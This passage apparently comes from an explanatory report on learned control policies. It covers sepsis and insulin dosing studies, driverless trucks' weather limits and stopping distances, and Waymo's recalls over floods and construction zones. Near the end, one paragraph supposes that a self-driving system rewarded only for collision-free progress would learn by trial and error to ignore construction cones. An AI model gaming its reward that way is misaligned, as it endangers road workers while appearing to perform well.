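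Kalimouttou and colleagues had anticipated that an unmeasured factor might explain their result. They calculated that it would have to raise both agreement with the rule and the risk of death by more than 45 per cent to explain the whole result. Murray and colleagues consider that only moderately reassuring, since prompt antibiotics make a large difference in sepsis. Kalimouttou and colleagues also ran two checks for spurious associations and found none. In other checks, however, the result was no longer significant with two-hour steps, with equal weights for each part of the reward, or with a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99. The result justifies a trial, but because it depends on these settings, it is a poor reason to change treatment.

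Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before bedside use. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the intensive-care doctor Natalie Achamallah cautions that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* nevertheless cites the finding among the evidence for starting vasopressin earlier than guidelines suggest, while describing the best time as uncertain.

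A randomised trial now under way should help answer the medical question. The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial describes how hospitals alternate between starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine-equivalent dose of 0.1 and waiting until 0.4. The registry entry, *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, lists 2,050 participants and shows recruitment has ended. The trial compares two fixed thresholds, so even a clear benefit from starting early would not show that the learned rule picks the right hour for each patient.

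### Trials of learned insulin dosing

Insulin dosing suits a learned policy better than sepsis treatment does, because glucose responds within hours and a bad dose soon becomes apparent. The most advanced example is RL-DITR, which learned to adjust insulin for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* reports a trial in 16 patients whose average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, with no severe episodes of low glucose. The trial had no control group, and patients in hospital for high glucose generally improve with ordinary care, so it shows that the system is feasible but does not measure its advantage over a doctor.

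*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* evaluates a policy on past records and through clinicians' reviews. The policy's estimated reward exceeded the doctors' by 1.29 points on test patients from the original source, but by only 0.39 points on patients from elsewhere.

Researchers are also trying to put learned components inside insulin pumps. In *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) replace the engineered glucose forecast with a neural network and pass every dose through a fixed safety layer that keeps it within programmed bounds. They have tested the system only on virtual patients so far, and they pay particular attention to the patients who do worst, because a good average can hide dangerous lows in a few people.

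## What changes on a freight route, and how do driverless trucks respond?

Like an insulin pump, a driverless truck acts directly on the world, but it has much less time to correct a mistake. The pump adjusts its dose every five minutes. A truck travelling at 29 metres per second (about 65 miles per hour) covers 8.7 kilometres in that time.

### Rain, roadworks and worn tyres

Driving software usually works in stages. Perception software uses readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to identify lanes, vehicles and other objects. Localisation software compares the readings with a stored map to work out where the truck is. Prediction software estimates where other road users will go next. A planner then picks a path and speed, and a controller converts them into steering, throttle and brake commands.

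| Change on the route | Stage it affects most | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, fog or dust | Sensing | Range shrinks, and drops or particles cause false readings |
| Dirt or ice on a sensor | Sensing | Part of the view goes missing for the whole trip |
| Roadworks, altered markings | Localisation and planning | The stored map shows lanes that no longer exist |
| Debris | Perception | Software detects a small, dark object too late |
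| Emergency scene | Prediction and planning | People stand in the road, and an officer's signals overrule the usual rules |
| Strong wind | Control | The trailer drifts sideways, especially if it is empty |
| Ice or standing water | Planning and control | The same brake command slows the truck less |
| Heavy load | Planning and control | The truck gains speed slowly, and its brakes overheat on long descents |
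| Worn or burst tyre | Control | Grip falls, or the truck pulls suddenly to one side |

Wind, ice, load and tyres change the transition function P, as the double-strength drug bag does, so how well the system copes depends largely on whether it can observe them. Load is fairly easy to observe, because a weighbridge can measure it before departure or software can estimate it from how fast the truck gains speed under a known engine force. Grip is much harder, since a tyre that rolls gently behaves almost the same on thin ice as on dry asphalt. The difference appears when the truck brakes or turns hard enough to need the missing grip, which may be too late.

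Roadworks often produce a delta novelty, a change that blocks the old path but leaves another of about the same length. For example, a row of cones may block the lane that trucks used before.

Human drivers also have trouble with these changes. *Rationale Behind Human-Led Autonomous Truck Platooning* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 53 major truck crashes in North America between 2021 and 2026. It attributes 31 to the truck's driver, 13 to other road users, and the remaining nine to mechanical failure, weather and surroundings. Weather looks minor partly because the paper counts some crashes on slippery roads as driver error. These include a truck that slid across the centre line of an icy Michigan road in January 2025 and one that hydroplaned in Texas a year later. Driving too fast for ice is a mistake, but the ice also contributes to the crash by making an ordinary speed unsafe.

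The mechanical cases include a burst tyre in Iowa and a wheel that came off a dump truck in British Columbia and hit an oncoming car. A proper inspection before the trip would have prevented the British Columbia crash. Drivers normally do this inspection, so a company that removes the driver must assign it to depot staff, and nobody checks the tyres again until the truck arrives.

Lu and colleagues drew on official investigations and news reports, so their sample favours crashes that attracted attention, and its percentages don't apply to truck crashes in general. The sample still shows that ice, water, tyres and queues at roadworks are ordinary hazards of trucking.

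### Which parts are learned?

Driverless trucks mix learned and hand-engineered software, and companies disclose little about which parts are learned. Perception is the stage most clearly learned from data. The developer Kodiak combines readings from its sensors in a large AI model called GigaFusionNet, according to 中财网's *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of Kodiak's latest safety report. Kodiak says the model improves its handling of rare cases.

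The Canadian developer Waabi and the Californian developer PlusAI describe their models as end-to-end, which usually means that learning covers the whole path from sensor readings to a driving plan, not just perception. Waabi says its models are also interpretable, so engineers can inspect the steps in between. It supplements the learned parts with duplicate steering, braking, power and computing hardware, and with software that monitors for faults.

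Aurora, which runs the best-known driverless service on US motorways, also automates its mapping. Aurora says that after a person has driven a new route once, its software labels the map's features with little or no human help. Faster mapping makes it easier to add routes. It could also let Aurora correct a map sooner after roadworks move the lanes, although the first truck to arrive would still have the old map.

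Aurora updates its driving policy in numbered releases, tests each one before putting it on the road, and keeps the policy fixed between releases.

### Stay within limits, then stop

Companies handle change mainly by restricting where and when a truck drives itself. Aurora, Kodiak, Waabi and PlusAI are all building Level 4 systems. A Level 4 system drives without human help inside its operational design domain, the set of conditions it is designed for, and must bring the vehicle to a safe state on its own if it can't continue.

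Some limits of the domain are easy to check. The system can use a clock to enforce a ban on night driving and a map to enforce a list of approved roads. A limit on rain is harder to enforce because it requires a measurement, a threshold and a forecast for the rest of the trip. The system also needs a margin, because a truck that waits until conditions are unacceptable must then look for a place to stop in those conditions.

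Lockridge (2026) reports in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* that Aurora designed its trucks to pull over to a safe location when they encounter a problem and to resume the trip when they can. Waabi's trucks choose among fallback strategies when the monitoring software detects a fault. Waabi rejects remote driving because of signal delay. With a half-second delay, a truck moving at 29 m/s would travel 14.5 metres before a remote steering command took effect. Waabi's remote staff give only high-level instructions, and the truck's own computers make the safety-critical decisions.

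Remote help of this kind suits a truck that has stopped before a closed road and needs a new route, but it can't help a truck with a tyre tread lying 100 metres ahead. Stopping also depends on the system detecting that it has a problem. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had to recall its cars over floods and road closures, and a truck will keep going on ice that its software has not detected.

Lu and colleagues propose that a human drive the leading truck while automated trucks follow it in a platoon, so that the driver's judgement is available in snow or at an unusual scene. They cite human error as a reason to automate and human judgement as a reason to keep a human leader. These reasons are compatible, because a driver who dozes on an empty motorway may still be better than software at reading a police officer's gestures. But the automated trucks would depend on the leader, who can also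 fall asleep or misjudge the ice.

Pulling over creates a hazard too. US rules require the driver of a stopped truck to set out warning triangles. On a divided highway, the furthest goes 200 feet (61 metres) behind the vehicle. A driverless truck has nobody to do this. In October 2026 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates US trucking companies, granted an exemption that lets operators of Level 4 trucks use cab-mounted warning beacons instead.

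Aurora says it demonstrated that the beacons would probably be at least as safe as the triangles. The Truck Safety Coalition, a campaign group, told the regulator that an exemption would be "regulatory malpractice" and objected to how little information was available. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents independent truckers, also opposed it, as Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* reports. (OOIDA publishes Land Line, and its members compete with driverless trucks.)

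A triangle placed 61 metres behind a stopped truck warns a driver approaching at 29 m/s about two seconds earlier than a beacon on the truck. But the beacon can start flashing as soon as the truck stops, while a person needs several minutes to set out triangles along the shoulder and is in danger while doing so. Which method prevents more collisions depends on how far away tired drivers notice each one, in rain and in clear weather.

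### How far ahead must the sensors reach?

The distance a truck needs to stop is

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed, t is the time before the brakes take effect and a is the deceleration. At 29 m/s, braking at 3 m/s² takes 29²/6, or about 140 metres. If a wet road reduces the deceleration to 2 m/s², braking takes about 210 metres. One second for the software to recognise the obstacle and the brakes to respond adds 29 metres, so the totals are 169 and 239 metres.

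The lidar on Kodiak's newest trucks detects objects reliably beyond 250 metres, according to its manufacturer, MicroVision (2026). With a range of exactly 250 metres, the truck would have 81 metres to spare on the dry road and 11 on the wet one. MicroVision gives no figure for rain, which scatters laser light and so shortens the lidar's range just when the truck needs more distance to stop.

Suppose that heavy rain cuts the range to 150 metres, a figure chosen only for illustration. A truck that kept to 29 m/s would travel 29 metres before braking and have 121 metres left. It would reach the obstacle at √(29² − 2 × 2 × 121), or about 19 m/s, which is 68 km/h. To stop within a range of r, its speed must not exceed

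v = −at + √(a²t² + 2ar)

For r = 150, a = 2 and t = 1, this gives 22.6 m/s, or about 50 miles per hour. The same policy could therefore cope with the rain if the truck slowed by roughly a fifth, provided that the software had correct values for both the range and the grip. On ice that allowed only 1 m/s², braking from 29 m/s would take about 420 metres, which is well beyond the lidar's stated range even in clear air.

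A stationary obstacle is the hardest case, because traffic that brakes normally is still moving forward. A truck can sometimes change lanes to avoid an object, and radar works better than lidar in rain, although it gives a coarser picture. The truck still needs to slow down, and a developer who claims that it can drive in rain should be able to state the speed, range and deceleration the claim relies on.

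### Aurora since April 2025

Aurora began driverless freight service between Dallas and Houston in April 2025, operating only by day. It then approved night driving and, in October 2025, a route of about 600 miles from Fort Worth to El Paso. FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* reported that the company was still testing in rain and heavy wind that month and expected to finish with a release in January 2026.

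The release came at about that time, after more than four million tests by Aurora's count. It covers rain, fog and heavy wind, and extends the service to Phoenix, Arizona. Aurora does not mention dust in its statements about newly approved weather, though dust is common on the desert roads of West Texas and Arizona. The nearest claim about dust comes from MicroVision, which says its lidar has performed well in dust and strong vibration on Kodiak's trucks.

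Aurora says that before this release, bad weather constrained its driverless operations in Texas about 40 per cent of the time in 2025. The company does not say how often "constrained" meant a delay, a cancelled trip or a person at the wheel. The figure is strikingly high for a mostly warm and dry part of the country. A frozen policy with narrow limits can be safe and still leave the truck idle for much of the year.

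The 40 per cent measures how often conditions approached or crossed a limit that Aurora had set, probably cautiously, so it can't be used as *f*, the number of harmful changes a year in the argument for adaptation. Aurora then widened the limits by testing the policy in worse weather. It has not yet published a comparable figure for 2026.

Longer routes make it harder for a truck to stay within its weather limits. Suppose each hour of a trip carries a 5 per cent chance of weather outside those limits, independently of the other hours. The chance of meeting such weather would be 19 per cent (1 − 0.95⁴) on a four-hour trip and 54 per cent on a fifteen-hour trip, which is about the length of the Phoenix route. The true difference is probably smaller, because real weather lasts for hours and forecasters can often predict it. Even so, a truck on the Phoenix route is more likely than one on a shorter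 route to need a safe place to stop far from its depot.

The commercial case is also strongest on that route. Jacobs explains in *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route* that a truck that needs no rest makes the trip of about 1,000 miles in roughly half the time, because a US truck driver may drive for only 11 hours before a 10-hour rest. Covering 1,000 miles in 15 hours requires an average speed of about 30 m/s. Slowing to 22.6 m/s because of rain for the whole trip would add about five hours.

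In July 2026 Aurora launched its second generation of driverless trucks, built by International, on its original Dallas–Houston route. According to Lockridge, the company expects the new hardware to last a million miles and cost at least 50 per cent less than the old. Land Line's *Driverless trucks surpass 100,000 miles in Texas* (2025) reported Aurora's earlier promise that the new hardware would extend the sensors' range and work in all weather. By July 2026 Aurora had ten driverless routes, apparently counting each direction separately, since its list contains five pairs of cities.

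Reports of the fleet's size differ because they describe different months and count different things.

| Date | Aurora's trucks | Driverless miles since launch | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late October 2025 | 5 driverless trucks in regular service | More than 100,000 | Land Line |
| Early 2026 | 30 trucks, 10 of them driverless | More than 250,000 | Jacobs |
| End of June 2026 | No count given | Nearly 440,000 | Lockridge |
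| 28 October 2026 | More than 20 new driverless trucks built and about to join the fleet | No count given | Land Line |

Aurora also told shareholders on 28 October that it expected to have 200 driverless trucks operating by the end of the year. That figure is a target, as is its forecast of tens of thousands by the end of the decade.

Aurora's driverless trucks have sometimes carried people. After the launch, the truck maker Paccar asked Aurora to put an observer in the driver's seat of its vehicles. Aurora says that the observer had no part in the driving and that Paccar's request did not follow a safety problem. On some trips in the newer trucks, a member of Aurora's roadside assistance team rides in the rear seat. These people don't drive, so the miles are evidence about the driving policy, but they are weaker evidence about how a truck would cope with a breakdown with nobody aboard,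 because someone was there to help.

### Safety cases and an outside review

Before the launch, Aurora completed a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a defined set of conditions. For example, a claim such as "the truck stops safely after losing a sensor" would support a broader claim about faults, and simulations and track tests would provide the evidence for it. Aurora used the same framework to approve night driving and the routes to El Paso, Phoenix and Laredo.

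This is a reasonable way to handle change, because engineers must ask which earlier claims still hold each time they extend the domain. Balloch's objection to relying on foresight applies here too, since a safety case has no test for a problem that nobody listed, apart from general tests such as whether the truck stops when its readings make no sense.

Edge Case, a safety consultancy, reviewed Aurora's safety case in 2026. According to Aurora, which chose the wording that reached the press, the reviewers found it well structured, in line with good industry practice, and up to date. The review has some value because an outside reader can catch missing claims and weak reasoning. But these findings concern the quality of the argument, and a company could earn them without any outsider measuring how its trucks brake in the rain.

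### Kodiak and Waabi

Kodiak started on slower roads and is only now moving to the motorway. Since December 2024 its trucks have hauled sand for Atlas Energy Solutions, a supplier to oil wells, in the Permian Basin of West Texas and New Mexico. Atlas owns the trucks, and nobody rides in the cab. Kodiak counted 35 of them at the end of June 2026, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). By the end of September there were 37, with a total of about 58,000 hours of paid driverless work. MicroVision also reports 37 trucks as of 3 November.

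Kodiak reports hours and Aurora reports miles, so the totals are hard to compare. Even at an average of 10 miles per hour, Kodiak's 58,000 hours would be 580,000 miles, more than Aurora had driven by the end of June. But low-speed driving is weak evidence about motorway braking, because braking distance rises with the square of speed. With a deceleration of 3 m/s², a truck travelling at 10 m/s stops in about 17 metres, compared with 140 metres at motorway speed. Kodiak's work in the Permian Basin is better evidence about dust, rough surfaces and hardware that has to run all day.

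In September 2026, Kodiak's trucks still carried a safety observer on the motorway between Dallas and Houston. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reported that, according to the company, the trucks were completing the trip without the observer taking control, and the observer would be removed by the end of the year. In early December, Kodiak was still preparing to start the driverless service for IKEA.

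Kodiak publishes an Autonomy Readiness Measure, the percentage of claims and evidence in its motorway safety case that it considers materially complete. The figure rose from 84 per cent in February to 93 per cent at the end of August and 99 per cent at the end of October. It measures progress through a list that Kodiak wrote itself, not the share of situations the truck can handle, and the last item could be harder than the rest. The company says it will not start the service until the whole list is complete, which is a stricter commitment than reaching a high percentage.

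Waabi is further behind in removing the driver. In December 2026 it announced that its trucks were hauling cement from Dallas to a data-centre site in West Texas, on motorways and city streets. It plans to begin driverless operation in 2027. The Russian-language report *Автономные грузовики Waabi уже выполняют перевозки цемента из Далласа на стройку дата-центра* (2026) notes that the company did not disclose how many trucks it used, how much cement they carried or whether a safety driver was in the cab. PlusAI was also hauling paid freight in Texas that month, with a safety driver.

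If a lane closure confuses a truck's software and the safety driver takes over, the load still arrives on time, so only a record of takeovers would reveal the failure. Kodiak's statement about its observer is more informative than a count of deliveries, but it would be more useful if it included the number of trips and the weather on each.

### Crashes and near misses

In the best-known crash of an automated truck, in April 2022, a truck operated by the developer TuSimple, with a safety driver aboard, suddenly veered left on a motorway in Arizona and hit a concrete barrier. The crash did not involve an unusual road or bad weather. Press accounts of an internal report said that someone had switched the system back on without restarting it properly, and the software then carried out a steering command about two and a half minutes old that it should have deleted. At 29 m/s, that command was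 meant for a stretch of road more than four kilometres back.

TuSimple blamed the crash on human error. Critics argued more convincingly that a safe system would refuse a steering command that old, whatever the person in the cab had done. The fault lay in how the system handled commands, so a simple engineered check on each command's age would have prevented the crash, while more varied training or learning in service would not. TuSimple later closed, as did the truck developers Embark and Starsky Robotics, according to Lu and colleagues.

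In June 2026, a human-driven Tesla Semi, an electric truck, struck two vehicles in Dayton, Nevada, and killed two people. The trucks do not have the Full Self-Driving mode that Tesla offers in its cars, and early statements suggested that the driver may have fallen asleep, according to the Los Angeles Times' *First recorded Tesla Semi crash kills two people in Nevada* (2026). If so, the crash is an example of the driver fatigue that automation is supposed to eliminate.

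Aurora told its shareholders in early 2026 that its driverless trucks had a perfect safety record after just over 250,000 miles.

### What can 440,000 miles show?

Suppose Aurora's trucks had no injury crashes in their first 440,000 driverless miles. If injury crashes happen independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the probability of none in n miles is e^(−λn). This falls to 5 per cent when λ is about 3/n, so having no injury crashes in n miles rules out higher rates with 95 per cent confidence. For 440,000 miles, the upper limit is 6.8 injury crashes per million miles.

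In the areas where Waymo's driverless taxis operate, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and the taxis have 0.67, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). A driver with the human rate would have a 19 per cent chance of covering 440,000 miles without an injury crash. Aurora would need about 800,000 miles without one to rule that rate out. The human rate gives a sense of scale but is not the right standard for trucks, because city streets have more junctions than motorways and a heavy truck does more damage than a car.

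Deaths are much rarer. If human truck drivers had one fatal crash every 50 million miles, a round number for illustration, a driverless fleet would have to drive 150 million miles without one to show that it was no worse. A fleet of 200 trucks that each drove 200,000 miles a year would need almost four years to cover that distance. Aurora covered less than 190,000 miles between its early 2026 count and the end of June. Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June, about 600 times Aurora's total.

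The evidence is weaker still for any particular change on the route. Aurora approved driverless trips in rain in early 2026, so fewer than 190,000 of its miles to the end of June could have been driven under that approval. If a tenth of those were wet, having no injury crashes in those 19,000 miles would only rule out rates above one per 6,300 miles. Ice, emergency scenes and burst tyres are rarer than rain. After each software release, it is also unclear how far the miles driven under the previous one still count as evidence.

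Developers therefore rely on simulations and track tests, which can repeat a burst tyre thousands of times. Aurora's four million tests are of this kind. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the simulated tyre behaves like a real one and whether someone thought to include the situation.

Almost all performance figures for driverless trucks come from the companies that operate them or from their suppliers. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association complained in 2025 that federal reporting is mostly voluntary and leaves truckers and the public uninformed. Crashes are a partial exception, because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered developers in 2021 to report those that involve automated driving. A crash report does not include how many times a truck pulled over, how long it stood on the shoulder, or how often it kept driving in conditions that should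 have stopped it.

Waymo also supplies its own mileage and crash figures, but it publishes them every quarter and compares them with police data for the same streets. A comparable record for trucks would break down miles by weather and software release and list every fallback stop with its cause. Outsiders could then begin to estimate how often harmful changes occur on a freight route and how quickly a company fixes its policy afterwards.

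## What do the robotaxi recalls over floods and road closures show?

By mid-2026, Waymo's driverless taxis had driven about 600 times as many miles as Aurora's trucks, so they had probably met far more floods, closed lanes and dead traffic signals. Their failures are also better documented. A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), including the number of vehicles affected, the events that led to the finding and the remedy. Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it carries out a recall by changing the software or the operating rules itself, without sending cars to a dealer.

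### A car that detected the flood and drove in

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and kept going. The flood swept it into a creek. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service* (2026) reported two flood incidents in the city, but the filing describes only this one.

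Waymo restricted its operations the same day and decided on a recall four days later. Vehicles that share a policy also share its mistakes. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles with the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system, and the filing estimates that all of them had the defect.

As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the cars' operational design domain by tightening its weather limits and changing their maps to keep them away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. As the filing describes them, these changes made the cars less likely to encounter water but did not change how they react to it.

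A month later, on 20 May, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and another unoccupied Waymo car drove onto a flooded road and got stuck. CarScoops reports that it stayed there for about an hour, until the water receded and a human driver could take over. Waymo uses National Weather Service alerts to prepare for bad weather, and said this storm had flooded the road before the service issued any alert. If the road had a low speed limit, the April restriction might not have covered it anyway. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026) adds that the storm delayed "a handful" of other cars.

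Waymo then restricted its service much more broadly. It halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and San Antonio had been without service since late April, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. The Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* also names Nashville.

A car can also be too cautious. In early May a Waymo car in Austin blocked a lane because of water on the road, while drivers in the next lane got through easily, according to witnesses cited in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*. Suppose the software puts the probability that a road is impassable at *p*. Driving on when it is impassable costs F, and stopping when it is passable costs B, the cost of a blocked lane. Stopping is the better choice when pF is greater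 than (1 − p)B, or

p > B / (B + F)

If losing a car to a flood is 100 times as bad as blocking a lane, the car should stop whenever *p* exceeds about 1 per cent. It will stop at many harmless puddles unless it can judge depth well. The San Antonio car slowed down, which is a sensible way to gain time for a better look, but it remained uncertain and didn't stop.

Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed its report, which NHTSA acknowledged on 11 May in a letter headed *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). Waymo does not appear to have described that remedy in a filing since, so it is not publicly known whether the cars now stop at deep water or still depend on staying away from it.

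### Thirteen cars in closed motorway lanes

The second recall of 2026 was about roadworks on motorways. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a construction zone. Road authorities had planned these closures. Waymo's safety committee began reviewing the events on 20 April and restricted motorway driving until the company had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them.

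Even after that, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes where crews were working. Elliot Slade, a passenger, told CBS News (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*) that his taxi sped up in a construction zone that month despite the signs and lights, and that police chased it.

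Waymo restricted motorway driving again on 19 May and decided to recall 3,871 vehicles on 8 June. It began installing new software on 16 June, started returning cars to motorways on 25 June and finished the update by 29 June. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

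The repair time *d*, defined earlier for frozen policies, was about five weeks from the second restriction to the first cars' return. The restriction took effect within a day of the Bay Area events. After that, Waymo lost journeys because of the faulty policy, but the policy put no more workers at risk. For a driverless service, restricting a faulty policy quickly therefore matters more to safety than repairing it quickly. Restriction was slower in Phoenix, where eight days passed between the first event and the next five, and the committee met only after all six.

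### The same problem in November

The June repair did not prevent further incidents. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, just south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's motorways on 11 November, calling its cars an "imminent hazard". The department said the incidents had happened despite the corrections Waymo made after May. Waymo then stopped motorway service in its other markets too.

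Just over four months had passed since cars began returning to motorways with the new software. People could easily have taken a quiet summer as proof that the update worked.

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488. One recall concerns closed motorway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall. The other followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed a police officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). Waymo had completed the update for this second recall on 6 November.

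To handle that junction, a car has to treat the officer's last signal as part of the current state even when its cameras no longer show the officer, and determine when that signal has expired. The TuSimple truck had the opposite fault: it executed a command that should have expired.

### When the traffic signals failed

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic signals across the city, and some of Waymo's cars froze and caused traffic jams. Waymo's software was designed to treat dark signals as four-way stops, but it sometimes requests a check before proceeding. Waymo said its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). The company promised a software update for the whole fleet.

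Robotaxis waiting for remote help can block traffic when many request it at once, even if each request is reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a power cut produces 90 requests a minute and remote staff can answer 60. The backlog grows by 30 a minute, so a car that requests help after 20 minutes has 600 requests ahead of it and waits ten minutes, perhaps in the middle of a junction.

Tests on a single car would miss this, because the delay depends on how many other cars need help at the same time. Power cuts and storms cause problems for many vehicles at once, but developers who plan to have one person supervise many vehicles usually assume that the vehicles' problems are independent.

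### What kind of change, and which part failed?

| Event | Class of change | What the cars did | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco power cut, December 2025 | Barrier: each junction takes longer | Mostly carried on under a rule for dark signals; some froze | Promised a software update |
| Phoenix ramp closures, April 2026 | Barrier, if the detour is longer | Carried on past the signs | Restricted motorway driving and improved its handling of closures |
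| San Antonio flood, April 2026 | Barrier | Slowed, then carried on | Tightened weather limits and changed maps |
| Bay Area lane closures, May 2026 | Delta, if an open lane runs alongside | Carried on between the cones | Restricted motorway driving, then updated the software |
| Atlanta flood, May 2026 | Barrier | Carried on and got stuck | Suspended service |

These classes describe only how each change affected the best route. The changes may not have been novelties in the strict sense, since floods and roadworks are ordinary events and the filings do not disclose what Waymo's training covered.

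Driving on was dangerous or forbidden at the flooded road and the closed ramps, but nothing physically stopped the cars at the point where they had to either continue or turn away. These barriers therefore lacked the physical obstruction that is supposed to make a barrier easy to notice.

The filings also don't show whether a learned component failed. Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank in both spring reports. According to the flood report, the car detected the water, so the error came afterwards, in judging the depth or in deciding what to do about it. A neural network or a rule written by an engineer could have handled either step. According to the roadworks report, the system gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, which would be a planning error, "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone, which would be a perception error.

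An earlier recall, over school buses, is more informative. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* traces the defect to a changed method for predicting other road users, in software that Waymo began releasing on 20 August 2025. That September, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a stopped school bus, then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still extended. School buses had not changed, and the dates suggest that the update made the policy worse at a familiar task. Any adaptation carries this risk, whether the system learns by itself or engineers install a new version.

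Waymo replaced that software in November 2025, but NHTSA opened an inquiry a year later because most of the violations it was examining had happened after the replacement. Waymo says it has received no citations over school buses since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

Two repairs did not fully work, but a system that retrained automatically in service would still need someone to label failures, as Waymo's safety committee did. A car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anything arrives sooner than one that takes the detour. If its reward were progress without a collision, as in the simple truck example at the start, trial and error would teach it to ignore the cones.

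### How safe are the taxis overall?

Waymo's average safety record is good by its own figures. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) cites company data from 170 million driverless miles showing that Waymo's cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. The injury-crash comparison given earlier also relies on Waymo's data. The newspaper's own analysis of federal records, reported in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), shows that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but the fleet there also grew.

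These findings are consistent with the recalls. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events behind its November recall, so those events would not appear in an injury rate, although they put road workers in danger. An average over all miles also gives little information about conditions that make up a tiny share of them. A regulator can reasonably accept that the taxis are generally safer than human drivers and still keep them off motorways until they can handle roadworks.

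The events allow a rough estimate of how often such a fault appears. Waymo's fleet drives around 50 million miles a quarter, so it would have driven about 21 million between 11 April and 18 May. The 13 reported entries happened on three dates. The filing doesn't give the share of miles driven on motorways, but if it was a tenth, entries happened on one date per 700,000 motorway miles. At that rate, a truck fleet with the same fault would have about an even chance of driving Aurora's 440,000 miles without the fault appearing. Three dates are too few for a reliable rate, but trucks could clearly have an undiscovered fault of this kind.

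### What carries over to trucks

The decisions robotaxis make are more relevant to freight than how they drive. Self-driving trucks also have to determine whether water is too deep, whether cones close a lane and when an officer's signal overrides a green light. They run on shared software, so one faulty release can send several trucks into the same closure.

A truck has to make these judgements from much further away. On the 40 mph road in San Antonio, a car that braked at 5 m/s² after a one-second delay would need about 50 metres to stop. The loaded truck in the earlier wet-road example needed 239 metres from 65 mph. Cones and standing water are much harder to interpret at that distance, so slowing early matters more for a truck. Water that would float a car may not move a loaded truck, but an articulated truck that enters a closed lane can't easily turn round or reverse out. Slade's taxi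 eventually left the motorway and pulled into a residential street, where a long trailer might have had no room to stop.

Pulling over is also harder for a truck, because it needs a long, firm shoulder. Roadworks often remove the shoulder, so the truck may have nowhere to pull over where it needs to. If it stops in the lane instead, B in the earlier formula includes a possible collision at motorway speed. If B rises tenfold while F stays the same, the threshold for stopping rises from about 1 per cent to 9 per cent. In practice F rises too, because a heavy truck that hits road workers can kill several people. A developer therefore can't reuse a taxi's threshold in a truck without recalculating both B and F.

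Fixed routes are the truck operator's main advantage. Waymo has to track closures across whole cities, whereas a company with a few routes could check every planned closure before each departure. This might have prevented the Phoenix events, but it would help less with a flash flood or a crash scene that appears after the truck has left. Depot staff can also hold a truck until a storm passes, but on a fifteen-hour trip the weather at departure is a poor guide to the weather at the end. A truck stranded in the West Texas desert could also wait much longer for help than the car stranded in Atlanta, which waited about an hour for a driver in the middle of a city.

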